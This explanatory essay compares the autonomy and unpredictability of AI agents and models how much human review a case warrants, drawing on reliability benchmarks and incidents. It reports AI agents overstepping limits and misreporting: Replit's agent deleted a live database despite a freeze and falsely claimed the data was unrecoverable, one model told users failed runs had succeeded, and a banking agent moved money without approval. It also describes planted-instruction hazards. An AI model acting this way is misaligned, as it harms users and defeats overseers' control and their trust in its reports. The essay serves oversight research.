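Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Most models coped well with tool failures and changes of format, but rewording the instructions made some much less accurate.

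Confidence calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench from a very low base, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had got right. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it worsened in some of the newest models. A company could therefore estimate fairly well how many of an agent's answers were wrong without being able to tell which ones.

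The team's dashboard page *Benchmark: GAIA* shows how little the overall trend reveals about a particular agent. The least accurate of its 15 agents gets 12.9% of the questions right and the most accurate 79.2%, yet both score 0.84 on outcome consistency. The least accurate agent is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. The four most accurate agents all score 0.83 or 0.84, while the middle ten score between 0.58 and 0.82. As models improve from very low accuracy, they may therefore become less consistent before becoming more consistent, which would explain some of the slow progress in reliability. The most accurate agent also has the lowest discrimination on the page, at 0.57, so its confidence would be little help to a reviewer choosing which few answers to check.

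Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, that reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Newer models

Tests of models released since then have found the same gap between what an agent can do and what it does every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks written by working engineers, with five runs of each task. The tests took place in October 2026, and graders awarded partial credit. The table below shows the results for three of the models, and its last column is the average standard deviation between runs of the same task.

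| Model | Average score | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 | 7.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 | 16.9 points |

Opus 5.5 can do more tasks perfectly, but Astra repeats its successes more often. The difference between their average scores is not statistically significant. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus for people who can make several attempts and check them, and Astra for people who need a single attempt to be right. Fable 5.1 varied most on individual tasks, but its good and bad runs cancelled out, so its score for the whole benchmark was the steadiest of the seven. A company that looked only at a monthly average could easily miss this variation. The figures probably exaggerate how erratic these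 models are at everyday work, since Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are difficult for current models.

Changes in an agent's surroundings can hurt its performance more than the earlier tests suggested. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models tasks in a set of simulated apps, then repeated them with up to four hazards added: a request from someone other than the user to change the task, an instruction planted in a record, a message asking the agent to alter something in an unrelated app, and a tool error that left it unclear whether the action had gone through. The task and the correct result stayed the same, but the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

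When the hazards were added, Fable 5.1's pass rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and Astra's from 90.8% to 72.5%. As robustness ratios, these would be about 0.58 and 0.80. On GAIA, by contrast, all 15 agents on the Princeton team's dashboard score at least 0.91 for robustness to format changes. Astra ranked fifth without the hazards and first with them, so the test without hazards was a poor guide to which agent would perform best with them. The most damaging hazard was a request from someone with no authority to change the task, which made the models fail an average of 42% of the tasks they had passed without hazards. Planted instructions made them fail about 10%.

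Agents' own reports also became less trustworthy. The share of Fable 5.1's failed runs in which it told the user it had succeeded rose from 62% to 82%. The planted instructions reduced passes by 3.6% when they arrived by email and by 24.3% when they arrived by text message. Lia and Dipta designed the hazards themselves, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings, but the large difference between email and text messages is a reason to test an agent in the setting where it will work.

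### Random and systematic errors

An agent whose mistakes vary needs different treatment from one that keeps making the same mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated these kinds of error in models using a standard statistical formula, in which error equals bias squared plus variance. Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model always chooses the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Variance is the part that changes from run to run, as when the model jumps between answers.

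Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If a model's code passes a particular software test in 80% of runs, its error on that test is 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias squared and 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A model whose code never passes has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of zero. High error-incoherence means that the errors are mostly random, but there may be very few of them, so error-incoherence alone does not show how much oversight an agent needs.

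The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken. The models answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed software, usually attempting each item at least 30 times. The random share of their errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could have explained the result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were still more random.

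More capable models did not reliably make more systematic errors. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy questions but more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the goal before they could pursue it consistently.

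Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. This is useful for an agent that drafts something, since it can make several attempts before anyone uses the result. It is much less useful for an agent that acts, because the company usually can't undo a sent email or a completed payment and try again. Repeated attempts would not reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, but an ordinary test with a known answer might.

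Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The evidence on long tasks supports the claim about accidents better than the claim about unintended goals, because all of the main measurements used tasks with a clear right answer. The researchers acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly specified goal.

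### The case for grading by unpredictability

An agent's autonomy indicates whether a person is likely to see its mistakes, while measures of unpredictability come from the mistakes themselves. If oversight scales with autonomy, an agent that resets passwords alone and has an excellent record gets the same scrutiny as an erratic agent with equal autonomy. If oversight scaled with unpredictability, reviewers would largely leave the first agent alone and spend their time on the second. They would also catch an erratic agent that escapes attention because a tired clerk nominally approves its work.

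Rabanser and colleagues give the main argument for looking beyond accuracy, which is that a company can debug an agent or keep it away from certain tasks only if its failures stay in one identifiable area. Otherwise, the company has to check everything or accept the losses. In safety-critical engineering, a system that fails in expected ways is often preferable to one that fails less often but without warning.

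With good discrimination, a company could let an agent handle the half of its cases with the highest confidence and send the rest to people. This would work even if every confidence figure were too high, because only the ranking of the cases matters. At present, how well this works depends heavily on the agent and the task, since most models' confidence did a poor job of separating successes from failures on τ-bench.

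Companies could also require minimum scores before an agent leaves a pilot. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several well-known failures. For instance, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a test with reworded instructions might have shown that its compliance depended on the wording. This argument is plausible but made in hindsight, since they did not run the tests on the product beforehand. They recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, rather than proposing that unpredictability replace autonomy as the basis for oversight.

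### Predictable does not mean safe

An agent can be wrong in the same way every time. If developers reward a customer-service agent for closing cases quickly, it might learn to talk customers out of refunds they are owed. If it did this every day, however customers phrased their requests, its managers could forecast the results accurately. Under a rule that gave the most predictable agents the least oversight, this agent would receive little.

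Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient, and want companies to use it alongside human oversight, sandboxed tests and monitoring. This answers the objection to the metrics themselves, but the objection still applies to using them as the only basis for oversight. Foreseeing an error protects people only if someone then fixes it, blocks it or decides that it is harmless, and deciding that it is harmless requires a judgement about the stakes.

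Developers could also improve the scores without improving the agent. An agent that refused every request would be perfectly consistent, and one that always stated its average success rate would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is harder to cheat because an agent gets the best expected result by stating its true chance of success. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for the scores could create a false sense of security. They recommend benchmarks that keep generating new versions of their tasks, which would make it harder for agents to look up the answers.

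Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that a different but equally reasonable set of tasks could move a model's score by about 3 to 6 points, while running the same set again would move it by less than 2. When the Princeton team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' calibration improved, because some of their apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that the benchmark marked wrong. The team also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. It advises companies to build tests from their own work. A bank would learn more from testing an agent on its own invoices than on an airline's refunds, though it would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the agent.

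An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer, so there would be no need to measure its unpredictability separately. Rabanser and colleagues agree but think agents are a long way from that limit. In high-stakes work without supervision, they would want an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before they stopped worrying about how the remaining errors were distributed, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. For a tool that suggests product names, however, they would welcome even poor consistency and let users ignore that score.

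Rare but severe failures are the hardest problem for this approach. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear among them. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Reporting safety separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do, keeps a good average from hiding a disaster that happened during the test, but failures too rare to occur in the test still go undetected. If an agent has paid 130 invoices correctly and has permission to empty the company's account, the amount it could lose should count for more than its record in deciding how closely to oversee it.

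## How autonomy and unpredictability come apart

Real systems, like the four imaginary invoice systems, combine autonomy and unpredictability in different ways. A pocket calculator has very little of either. Other examples include a chatbot that could not act but gave surprising answers, a coding agent that deleted a company's database, and a railway that has run without drivers since 2002 and is rarely late.

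### A chatbot that could only give advice

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to tell business owners about the city's rules. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that some of its answers would have led them to break the law. The chatbot said that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, it firmly said no. Reporters then asked the identical question twice, and both replies were very different from the lawyer's. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time. It had also added a warning not to use the answers as professional advice, but the chatbot told a reporter that it could be used that way.

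The chatbot was still inconsistent more than a year later. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes it refusing a question about business trash disposal, then answering in detail when auditors asked again. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while the same question about a "5 year old kid" worked. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The city claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors replied that the figure for August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if the city had counted every question asked. Neither figure would have helped a shopkeeper tell which answers to distrust. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, after a new mayor called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI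 chatbot* (2026).

However erratic its answers were, the chatbot had almost no autonomy, in the sense that it could not issue a permit or change a record. A wrong answer did harm only if somebody followed it. An employer, for example, still had to decide to take workers' tips.

The employer is less clearly a safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues group customer-service chatbots with unattended workflows, because nobody reviews the output before the customer receives it. The business owners could have checked the official pages or called a lawyer, but they were asking because they didn't know the law, so they were poorly placed to notice a mistake. The city had no reason to assume that users would catch the chatbot's errors.

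### A coding agent with access to live data

Replit's coding agent could carry out a mistaken action without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the agent in July 2025 when it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it himself.

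During the freeze, the agent had a lot of autonomy in practice, even though Lemkin's instructions gave it very little, because it had direct access to the live database and no software made it wait for him. SaaStr had not realised that the same database was also used for testing. Anyone who graded the agent by its instructions would have rated its autonomy several levels too low.

Nobody foresaw when the agent would ignore the freeze, and its explanation afterwards was not much help. It wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) caution in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model's account of its reasoning can be plausible without necessarily being true.

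Replit responded by separating the test database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the test database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. These measures made one kind of unexpected behaviour much less harmful, but they did not make the agent's behaviour easier to predict.

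### Trains without drivers

The Copenhagen Metro is both autonomous and predictable. Metroselskabet, the company that owns the metro, describes the trains as driverless and automatically controlled in *Customer satisfaction*. They have carried passengers on more than a billion journeys since 2002, including about 135 million in 2025, according to the company's *About the Metro*.

Metroselskabet's *Operational stability of the Copenhagen Metro* (2025) reports that departures were 99.3% punctual in 2025, and 99% punctual during rush hour. The company calculates this by dividing the day into three-minute intervals and comparing the number of trains that left with the number that should have. Metro Magazine reported a rate of more than 99% in the metro's early years, and Metro Service, which operated the trains, reported 98.7% for 2014.

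The metro's trains, which are not AI agents, follow a schedule that staff load in advance, and a supervision system adjusts their running to keep to it. Nobody decides when each train starts and stops, but the trains run on their own tracks and have almost no choice about how to reach the next station. Although this is not evidence that a coding agent could work alone and be equally predictable, it shows that a system can run without people operating it and still be predictable if its designers leave few decisions open.

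In January 2026, a bad month for this system, punctuality on two of its four lines fell to 98.4%, and to 97% in rush hour, after signal failures, train faults and bad weather, according to Metroselskabet's *Board meeting*. Punctuality is also a poor measure of safety, since one serious collision would barely change the yearly average.

ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) describes such a collision, a 2009 crash that killed nine people on Washington's Metro. The trains had always carried operators but also had some automatic driving features, which the transit authority switched off after the crash. Federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in a different system, the automated signalling that keeps trains apart. Randy Clarke, who runs the authority, says the crash had nothing to do with the automatic driving, which the authority restored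 on one line in 2024 and on the others in 2025. Clarke supports further automation and so is not a neutral judge, but the investigators' finding supports his claim, and having operators do more of the driving did not fix the signalling.

### Fixed rules that surprised their owners

Software can follow fixed rules and still do something that nobody responsible for it expected. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how a brokerage lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a program that sent customers' orders to the market.

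Knight had stopped using Power Peg, one of this program's functions, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code, which reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody reviewed the installation.

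On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The eighth server did exactly what its code specified and would have scored highly on a test of repeatability. Its behavior surprised Knight because the firm did not know what was on the server. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. An engineer who remembered the old code and read the emails might have anticipated the problem.

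The program's autonomy helps explain the size of the loss. No person approved the individual orders, and no automatic limit stopped them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block trading. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. The SEC warned that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

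### Why autonomy and unpredictability often rise together

An AI agent usually has much more choice than a train or an order router. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent. A user who asks for a working checkout sets the goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it. Reed and colleagues argue that this freedom makes an agent's actions hard to predict, particularly if it can also recruit other agents.

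The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences, while an agent with a fixed procedure has one. Most of those sequences may be harmless, but nobody can review them all beforehand. Consistent with this explanation, the Princeton reliability study found that reliability improved more on airline tasks than on GAIA's open-ended questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured setting of the airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but note that other differences between the benchmarks could be responsible.

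More autonomy also tends to mean harder and less familiar work. For example, an agent that handles a whole inbox of invoices, instead of only the routine ones a person passes on, also gets unusual invoices that no one has tested it on. On GAIA's harder questions, most models became less consistent in how much time and money they used, and their confidence became a slightly worse guide to their results. However, difficulty had no systematic effect on how well they handled rewording, tool failures or format changes, so harder work does not worsen every kind of unpredictability.

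Autonomous agents also tend to work for longer between human checks, which gives them more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, independent of the other steps. The chance of at least one harmful error in *n* steps is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% over 10 steps and 39% over 500. The user can be much less sure of a clean run over 500 steps, even though the agent is just as reliable at each step.

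Uncertainty about whether a run will contain an error is greatest at about 693 steps, where the chance of an error is 50%, and falls after that. Over 5,000 steps the chance is about 99.3%, so the user can be almost certain that something will go wrong, though they can't tell where.

### When errors are not independent

The 39% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong for the same reason. The table below keeps the chance of an error at 0.1% for each of the 500 steps and changes only how the errors are related.

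| Relation between errors | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors in a run that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Every step fails or none does | 0.1% | 500 |
| Independent | 39% | About 1.3 |
| Never more than one in a run | 50% | 1 |

Every row averages half an error per run. When errors cluster, most runs are clean and a few are disastrous. A company that estimated the risk by multiplying the chances for each step would greatly overestimate how often runs go wrong and greatly underestimate how many errors a bad run contains.

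An agent's first mistake can also make later ones more likely. The chance of a run with no errors is still 61%, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors. If the agent checks its work and repairs some mistakes before they do harm, the 0.1% should include only the mistakes that get past its checks.

The same reasoning applies to a large number of agents. Suppose each of UBS's 12,700 personal agents had a 0.1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors were independent, about 13 agents would make one each day, and the bank could plan its staffing around them. If the errors all came from one shared flaw, such as a faulty model update, the bank would on average have none on 999 days out of 1,000 and 12,700 on the other, so it could learn very little about the risk from a month without errors.

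Knight's trades were of the second kind. They came from one old function on one server, so treating them as millions of separate events would have made what happened that morning seem practically impossible. Knight had also missed a hint in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and a checklist but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

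### Predictable results from unpredictable steps

More freedom can also make an agent's results easier to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) uses the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weaker player cannot predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does. But Kasparov's skill also lets the weaker player be quite confident that Kasparov will win.

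An agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, so researchers measure the consistency of its route and its outcome separately. Suppose each repair attempt by a coding agent works 80% of the time. If the agent has to stop and report after one attempt, its steps are easy to predict, but its outcome consistency is only 0.36. If it may test its work and try up to three times, and the attempts fail independently, it succeeds 99.2% of the time and its outcome consistency rises to about 0.97. However, its steps become less predictable, because it might make one, two or three attempts.

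Retrying works only if failures vary between attempts, the agent can tell that an attempt has failed, and failed attempts do no damage. A payment agent that receives an unclear error message might try again and pay the supplier twice.

In the chess example, everyone knows Kasparov's goal, and an odd move hurts nobody outside the game. An agent with real tools can cause harm while achieving its goal. It might get the shop's checkout working on every run but sometimes do so by switching off the fraud checks. A manager who checked only whether customers could pay would find the agent perfectly predictable. People need to be able to foresee the agent's side effects as well as its results, and success at the task is weak evidence about side effects.

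Human involvement can also make the result less predictable. While Knight's program was sending unwanted orders, staff tried to stop it by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This made the problem worse, because the flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well. The staff were working in a live market with no procedure for such an incident, so this is not evidence that people usually do more harm than good. But an intervention helps only if the person understands the system well, and the system's errors suggest that nobody does. Knight's staff could not yet identify the cause.

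Routine human review can also make outcomes less predictable. If two clerks disagree about which invoices look suspicious, a payment that the software would have handled the same way every time now depends on who is at work. The clerks may still prevent more losses than they cause. Their involvement reduces the system's autonomy, but whether it makes the outcome more predictable depends on how consistent and well informed they are.

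### Using one property to judge the other

If a regulator examined only an AI agent's autonomy and inferred its unpredictability, or the reverse, it would classify many agents roughly correctly. It would misclassify agents that are high in one property and low in the other.

If the regulator had looked only at autonomy and assumed that less autonomous systems were predictable, it would have misclassified New York's chatbot. The chatbot had no power to act, and people made all the decisions that mattered, so it would have qualified for light testing. Auditors exposed its inconsistency by asking the same question twice and changing the order of the words, but the regulator would have had no reason to do either. Businesses would have kept receiving illegal advice from a system the regulator had recorded as low-risk.

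A regulator that looked only at predictability, and assumed that predictable systems had little autonomy, would misclassify the Copenhagen Metro, which has no drivers but runs 99.3% of its departures on time. The regulator would then not consider who would help passengers if the signals failed and a train stopped in a tunnel. Copenhagen did plan for this, and Metro Magazine reported that the metro had nearly 100 stewards who monitored the system and assisted passengers. Clarke likewise expects Washington to need people to respond to emergencies, even if nobody drives the trains.

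## How much oversight a case warrants

Checking a payment takes work even when the payment is correct, so a company must decide which payments are worth checking. A simple model shows how autonomy and unpredictability each affect that decision, and why the size of the possible loss can matter more than either.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment, and the company could have someone check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the payment contains a harmful error that nothing else would stop, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops such an error, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, the review is worth its cost when

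*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If an error costs $5,000, a review costs $30, and reviewers stop 90% of errors, a review breaks even when the chance of error is 30 ÷ (0.9 × 5,000), or about 0.67%. The company should review payments that are more likely than that to be wrong and let the others through without review.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every case. If an agent is 99% sure of a payment, and its confidence is accurate, the chance of error is 1%. The payment then warrants review if an error would cost $5,000, but not if it would cost $1,000, because at that amount review is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 3.3%.

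Factories have long used this reasoning for parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defect through, then compared the result with the share of parts that were defective. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats his example of a television maker that spent $0.30 testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were, so the company wasted almost all of the $0.30 it spent on each test. When all the parts in a delivery are equally likely to be defective, the cheapest policy is to inspect either all of them or none.

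Deming's rule assumes that the defect rate is stable and that someone is monitoring it, so "no inspection" still means checking enough parts to notice a change. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that some factories never improved enough to stop inspecting every part. Agents fit the assumption of a stable defect rate less well than circuits do, because a new model or an edited prompt can suddenly change the error rate.

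### The four invoice systems in numbers

These invented numbers show what the rule implies for the four invoice systems. Each system handles 1,000 invoices and makes 20 errors, and the costs are the same as above. Fifty of the invoices are in foreign currency. In the clustered systems, those 50 invoices contain 18 of the 20 errors, while in the scattered systems every invoice is equally likely to be wrong. The clerk who checks the preparers' payments already stops 80% of errors of either kind. The question is whether to add a second reviewer.

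| System | Errors paid without extra review | Net gain from reviewing the 50 foreign invoices | Net gain from reviewing all 1,000 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered payer | 20 | $79,500 | $60,000 | Review 50 |
| Scattered payer | 20 | $3,000 | $60,000 | Review all |
| Clustered preparer | 4 | $14,700 | −$12,000 | Review 50 |
| Scattered preparer | 4 | −$600 | −$12,000 | No extra review |

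For the clustered payer, a foreign invoice has a 36% chance of being wrong. Reviewing all 50 would stop 16.2 errors on average, saving $81,000 at a cost of $1,500. The 950 domestic invoices contain only two errors, so reviewing them would cost $28,500 and save $9,000. For the scattered payer, every invoice has the same 2% chance of being wrong, which is well above the break-even point, so the company should review them all.

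The clerk reduces each of these chances by four-fifths. A foreign invoice from the clustered preparer still has a 7.2% chance of being wrong after the clerk's check, so it deserves a second review, but an invoice from the scattered preparer has a 0.4% chance, which is too low to justify spending $30 on one. The second reviewer would probably stop fewer than 90% of the errors that got past the clerk, so these figures overstate the value of a second review.

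Neither autonomy nor unpredictability correctly ranks the four systems by how many reviews they warrant. The two payers, which have no clerk, are equally autonomous, but the one with clustered errors warrants 50 reviews and the one with scattered errors warrants 1,000. Of the two preparers, which have a clerk, the scattered one is less predictable, but it warrants no extra reviews, while the clustered one warrants 50.

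The scattered preparer is not the safest system, even though it warrants no extra reviews. Its errors cost $20,000, compared with $5,300 for the clustered preparer's remaining errors and reviews combined. Reviewing is a poor remedy for rare errors that could be anywhere. The company would do better to pay someone to study past mistakes, because finding a pattern as strong as the clustered preparer's would save $14,700 for every 1,000 invoices.

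Knowing where errors are likely can also replace having a person check every payment. With 50 well-chosen reviews, the payer with clustered errors lets 3.8 errors through on average, about as many as the four that get past a clerk who looks at all 1,000 payments from the preparer with scattered errors.

A company that cannot afford every worthwhile review has to rank them. According to *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed number of equally costly checks should go first to the cases where a check removes the most error. These are not always the cases where errors are most likely, because the checker may fail in the same circumstances as the agent. In the invoice example, reviewing a foreign invoice prevents an average loss of $1,620 for the clustered payer and $324 for the clustered preparer, while reviewing any invoice from the scattered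 payer prevents an average loss of $90. If the company could do only 50 reviews, it should use them all on the clustered payer, even though the scattered payer is just as autonomous and much harder to predict.

Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how much it delays the reviewer's other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay as a downside of reviewing, so a busy team should require a higher chance of error before it stops to check something.

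Selective review has done well in at least one document-processing system. In *MADP* (2026), people reviewed 15% of documents and accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 85% for automated processing with no review. This took the equivalent of 7 full-time staff, compared with 23 for processing by hand. If these figures count whole documents, and both versions began with the same errors, about nine in ten of the reviewed documents must have contained a mistake, which would be remarkably good targeting. But the comparison group includes conventional invoice software, so some of the improvement may have come from a better system rather than the reviewers.

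The clerk's 80% success rate also depends on the agent waiting for the clerk. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, required them to get approval for a particular action and amount before acting. One of the four models never broke this rule in 67 attempts, while another broke it in 17 of 64. In 12 of those 17 it acted without any approval, and in the other five it exceeded the approved amount, once by transferring $51,800 when it had approval for $43,650.

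If the scattered preparer bypassed the clerk in 12 of every 64 payments, the clerk would stop only 65% of the preparer's errors, and seven would get through instead of four. Reviewing every invoice would then produce a small net gain of $1,500, if the agent could not bypass the second reviewer too. The 12-in-64 rate comes from tasks that were not ordinary invoices, so it may not apply here, but a human can catch an agent's errors only if something makes the agent stop for review.

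### Putting the stakes first

If each error cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, reviewing everything would become the best policy for three of the four systems. The exception is the clustered preparer, whose domestic invoices would still contain too few errors to justify review. The next table shows how large the loss per error must be before a review is worthwhile.

| System | Review foreign invoices if an error costs more than | Review domestic invoices if an error costs more than |
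|---|---|---|
| Clustered payer | $93 | $15,833 |
| Scattered payer | $1,667 | $1,667 |
| Clustered preparer | $463 | $79,167 |
| Scattered preparer | $8,333 | $8,333 |

Below $93, none of the systems warrants any extra review, and above $79,167 all of them warrant a review of every invoice. Autonomy and unpredictability affect the decision only between those two figures.

This is the basis for the view that oversight should scale with the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* largely takes this position and recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. The tiers Dayos uses for its IT requests follow similar logic.

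The formula doesn't put the stakes first, since doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the chance of error. The best argument for doing so is that the stakes vary more and are easier to find out. In the example, the clerk changes the value of a review by a factor of five, and the pattern in the errors changes it by a factor of 18 on foreign invoices. The sums on a company's invoices could easily range from $50 to $500,000, a factor of 10,000. The company can also read the sum before it has any record of the agent's mistakes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about reversibility, which depends on the action and not on who authorises it. For example, nobody can unsend an email, whether a person or an agent decided to send it.

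High enough stakes can also make review the wrong response. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds the option of not acting, and finds that checking is worthwhile only in a middle range of stakes. Below that range, the agent should act without checking. Above it, even a successful check leaves too much risk to act, unless the check is reliable enough to rule that risk out.

Suppose a person could process an invoice without error for $80. After a review, an invoice from the scattered payer still has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $5,000, the expected loss is $10, so the agent and the reviewer together cost $40 and are the better choice. If an error costs $50,000, the expected loss alone is $100, which is more than the $80 for manual processing, so the company should take those payments away from the agent.

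However, the loss is often hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's formula but notes that the cost of letting a defect through is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Agents make estimation harder because their mistakes may have little to do with the job someone assessed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that sorting systems into risk tiers assumes each system has clear limits and a fairly stable level of risk, and that agents strain both assumptions.

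In an Anthropic experiment, an agent ran an office vending machine. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anyone assessing the stakes beforehand would have thought of unsold drinks. The losses were trivial, but a company can't know the most an agent could lose without knowing what the agent might do. The stakes are therefore easiest to judge when permissions rule out most actions, as when an agent can pay only approved suppliers and only up to a fixed sum. When an agent has broad access, its unpredictability also makes the stakes harder to judge.

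Losses too small to attract attention individually can also add up. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, classes a loss under $100,000 as negligible if nobody is seriously hurt. But it rates probability separately for a single item and for a fleet, and an accident that is unlikely for one vehicle may be likely to happen somewhere among thousands. If each of UBS's 12,700 personal agents wasted $100 a month, no single case would deserve a review, yet the bank would lose $1.27 million a month. A company that scales oversight with the stakes has to add up the losses from all its similar agents, particularly if one fault could affect them all.

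### Letting autonomy set the standard

Rabanser and colleagues take both autonomy and unpredictability into account. They recommend that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable its measured behaviour should have to be. When a person checks the agent's work, an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying, which they think is how coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

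Rabanser and colleagues do not say how much the standard should rise, but a figure can be calculated from the review model. If each error costs $5,000, an agent that pays suppliers on its own needs no extra review as long as it errs on fewer than 0.67% of invoices. If a clerk stops 80% of its errors, the limit rises to 3.3%. If each error costs $50,000, the limits fall to 0.067% and 0.33%. An agent that errs at random on 2% of invoices meets only the 3.3% limit, so it should work with a clerk and handle only the invoices where an error costs less.

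Applying the standard separately to each kind of work makes better use of a predictable agent. The clustered payer errs on about 0.2% of domestic invoices and could pay those on its own at the lower stakes. It errs on 36% of foreign invoices, which is too many even with a clerk checking them. Its overall error rate of 2% doesn't show this difference. Lonkar likewise wants separate limits for critical errors, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign.

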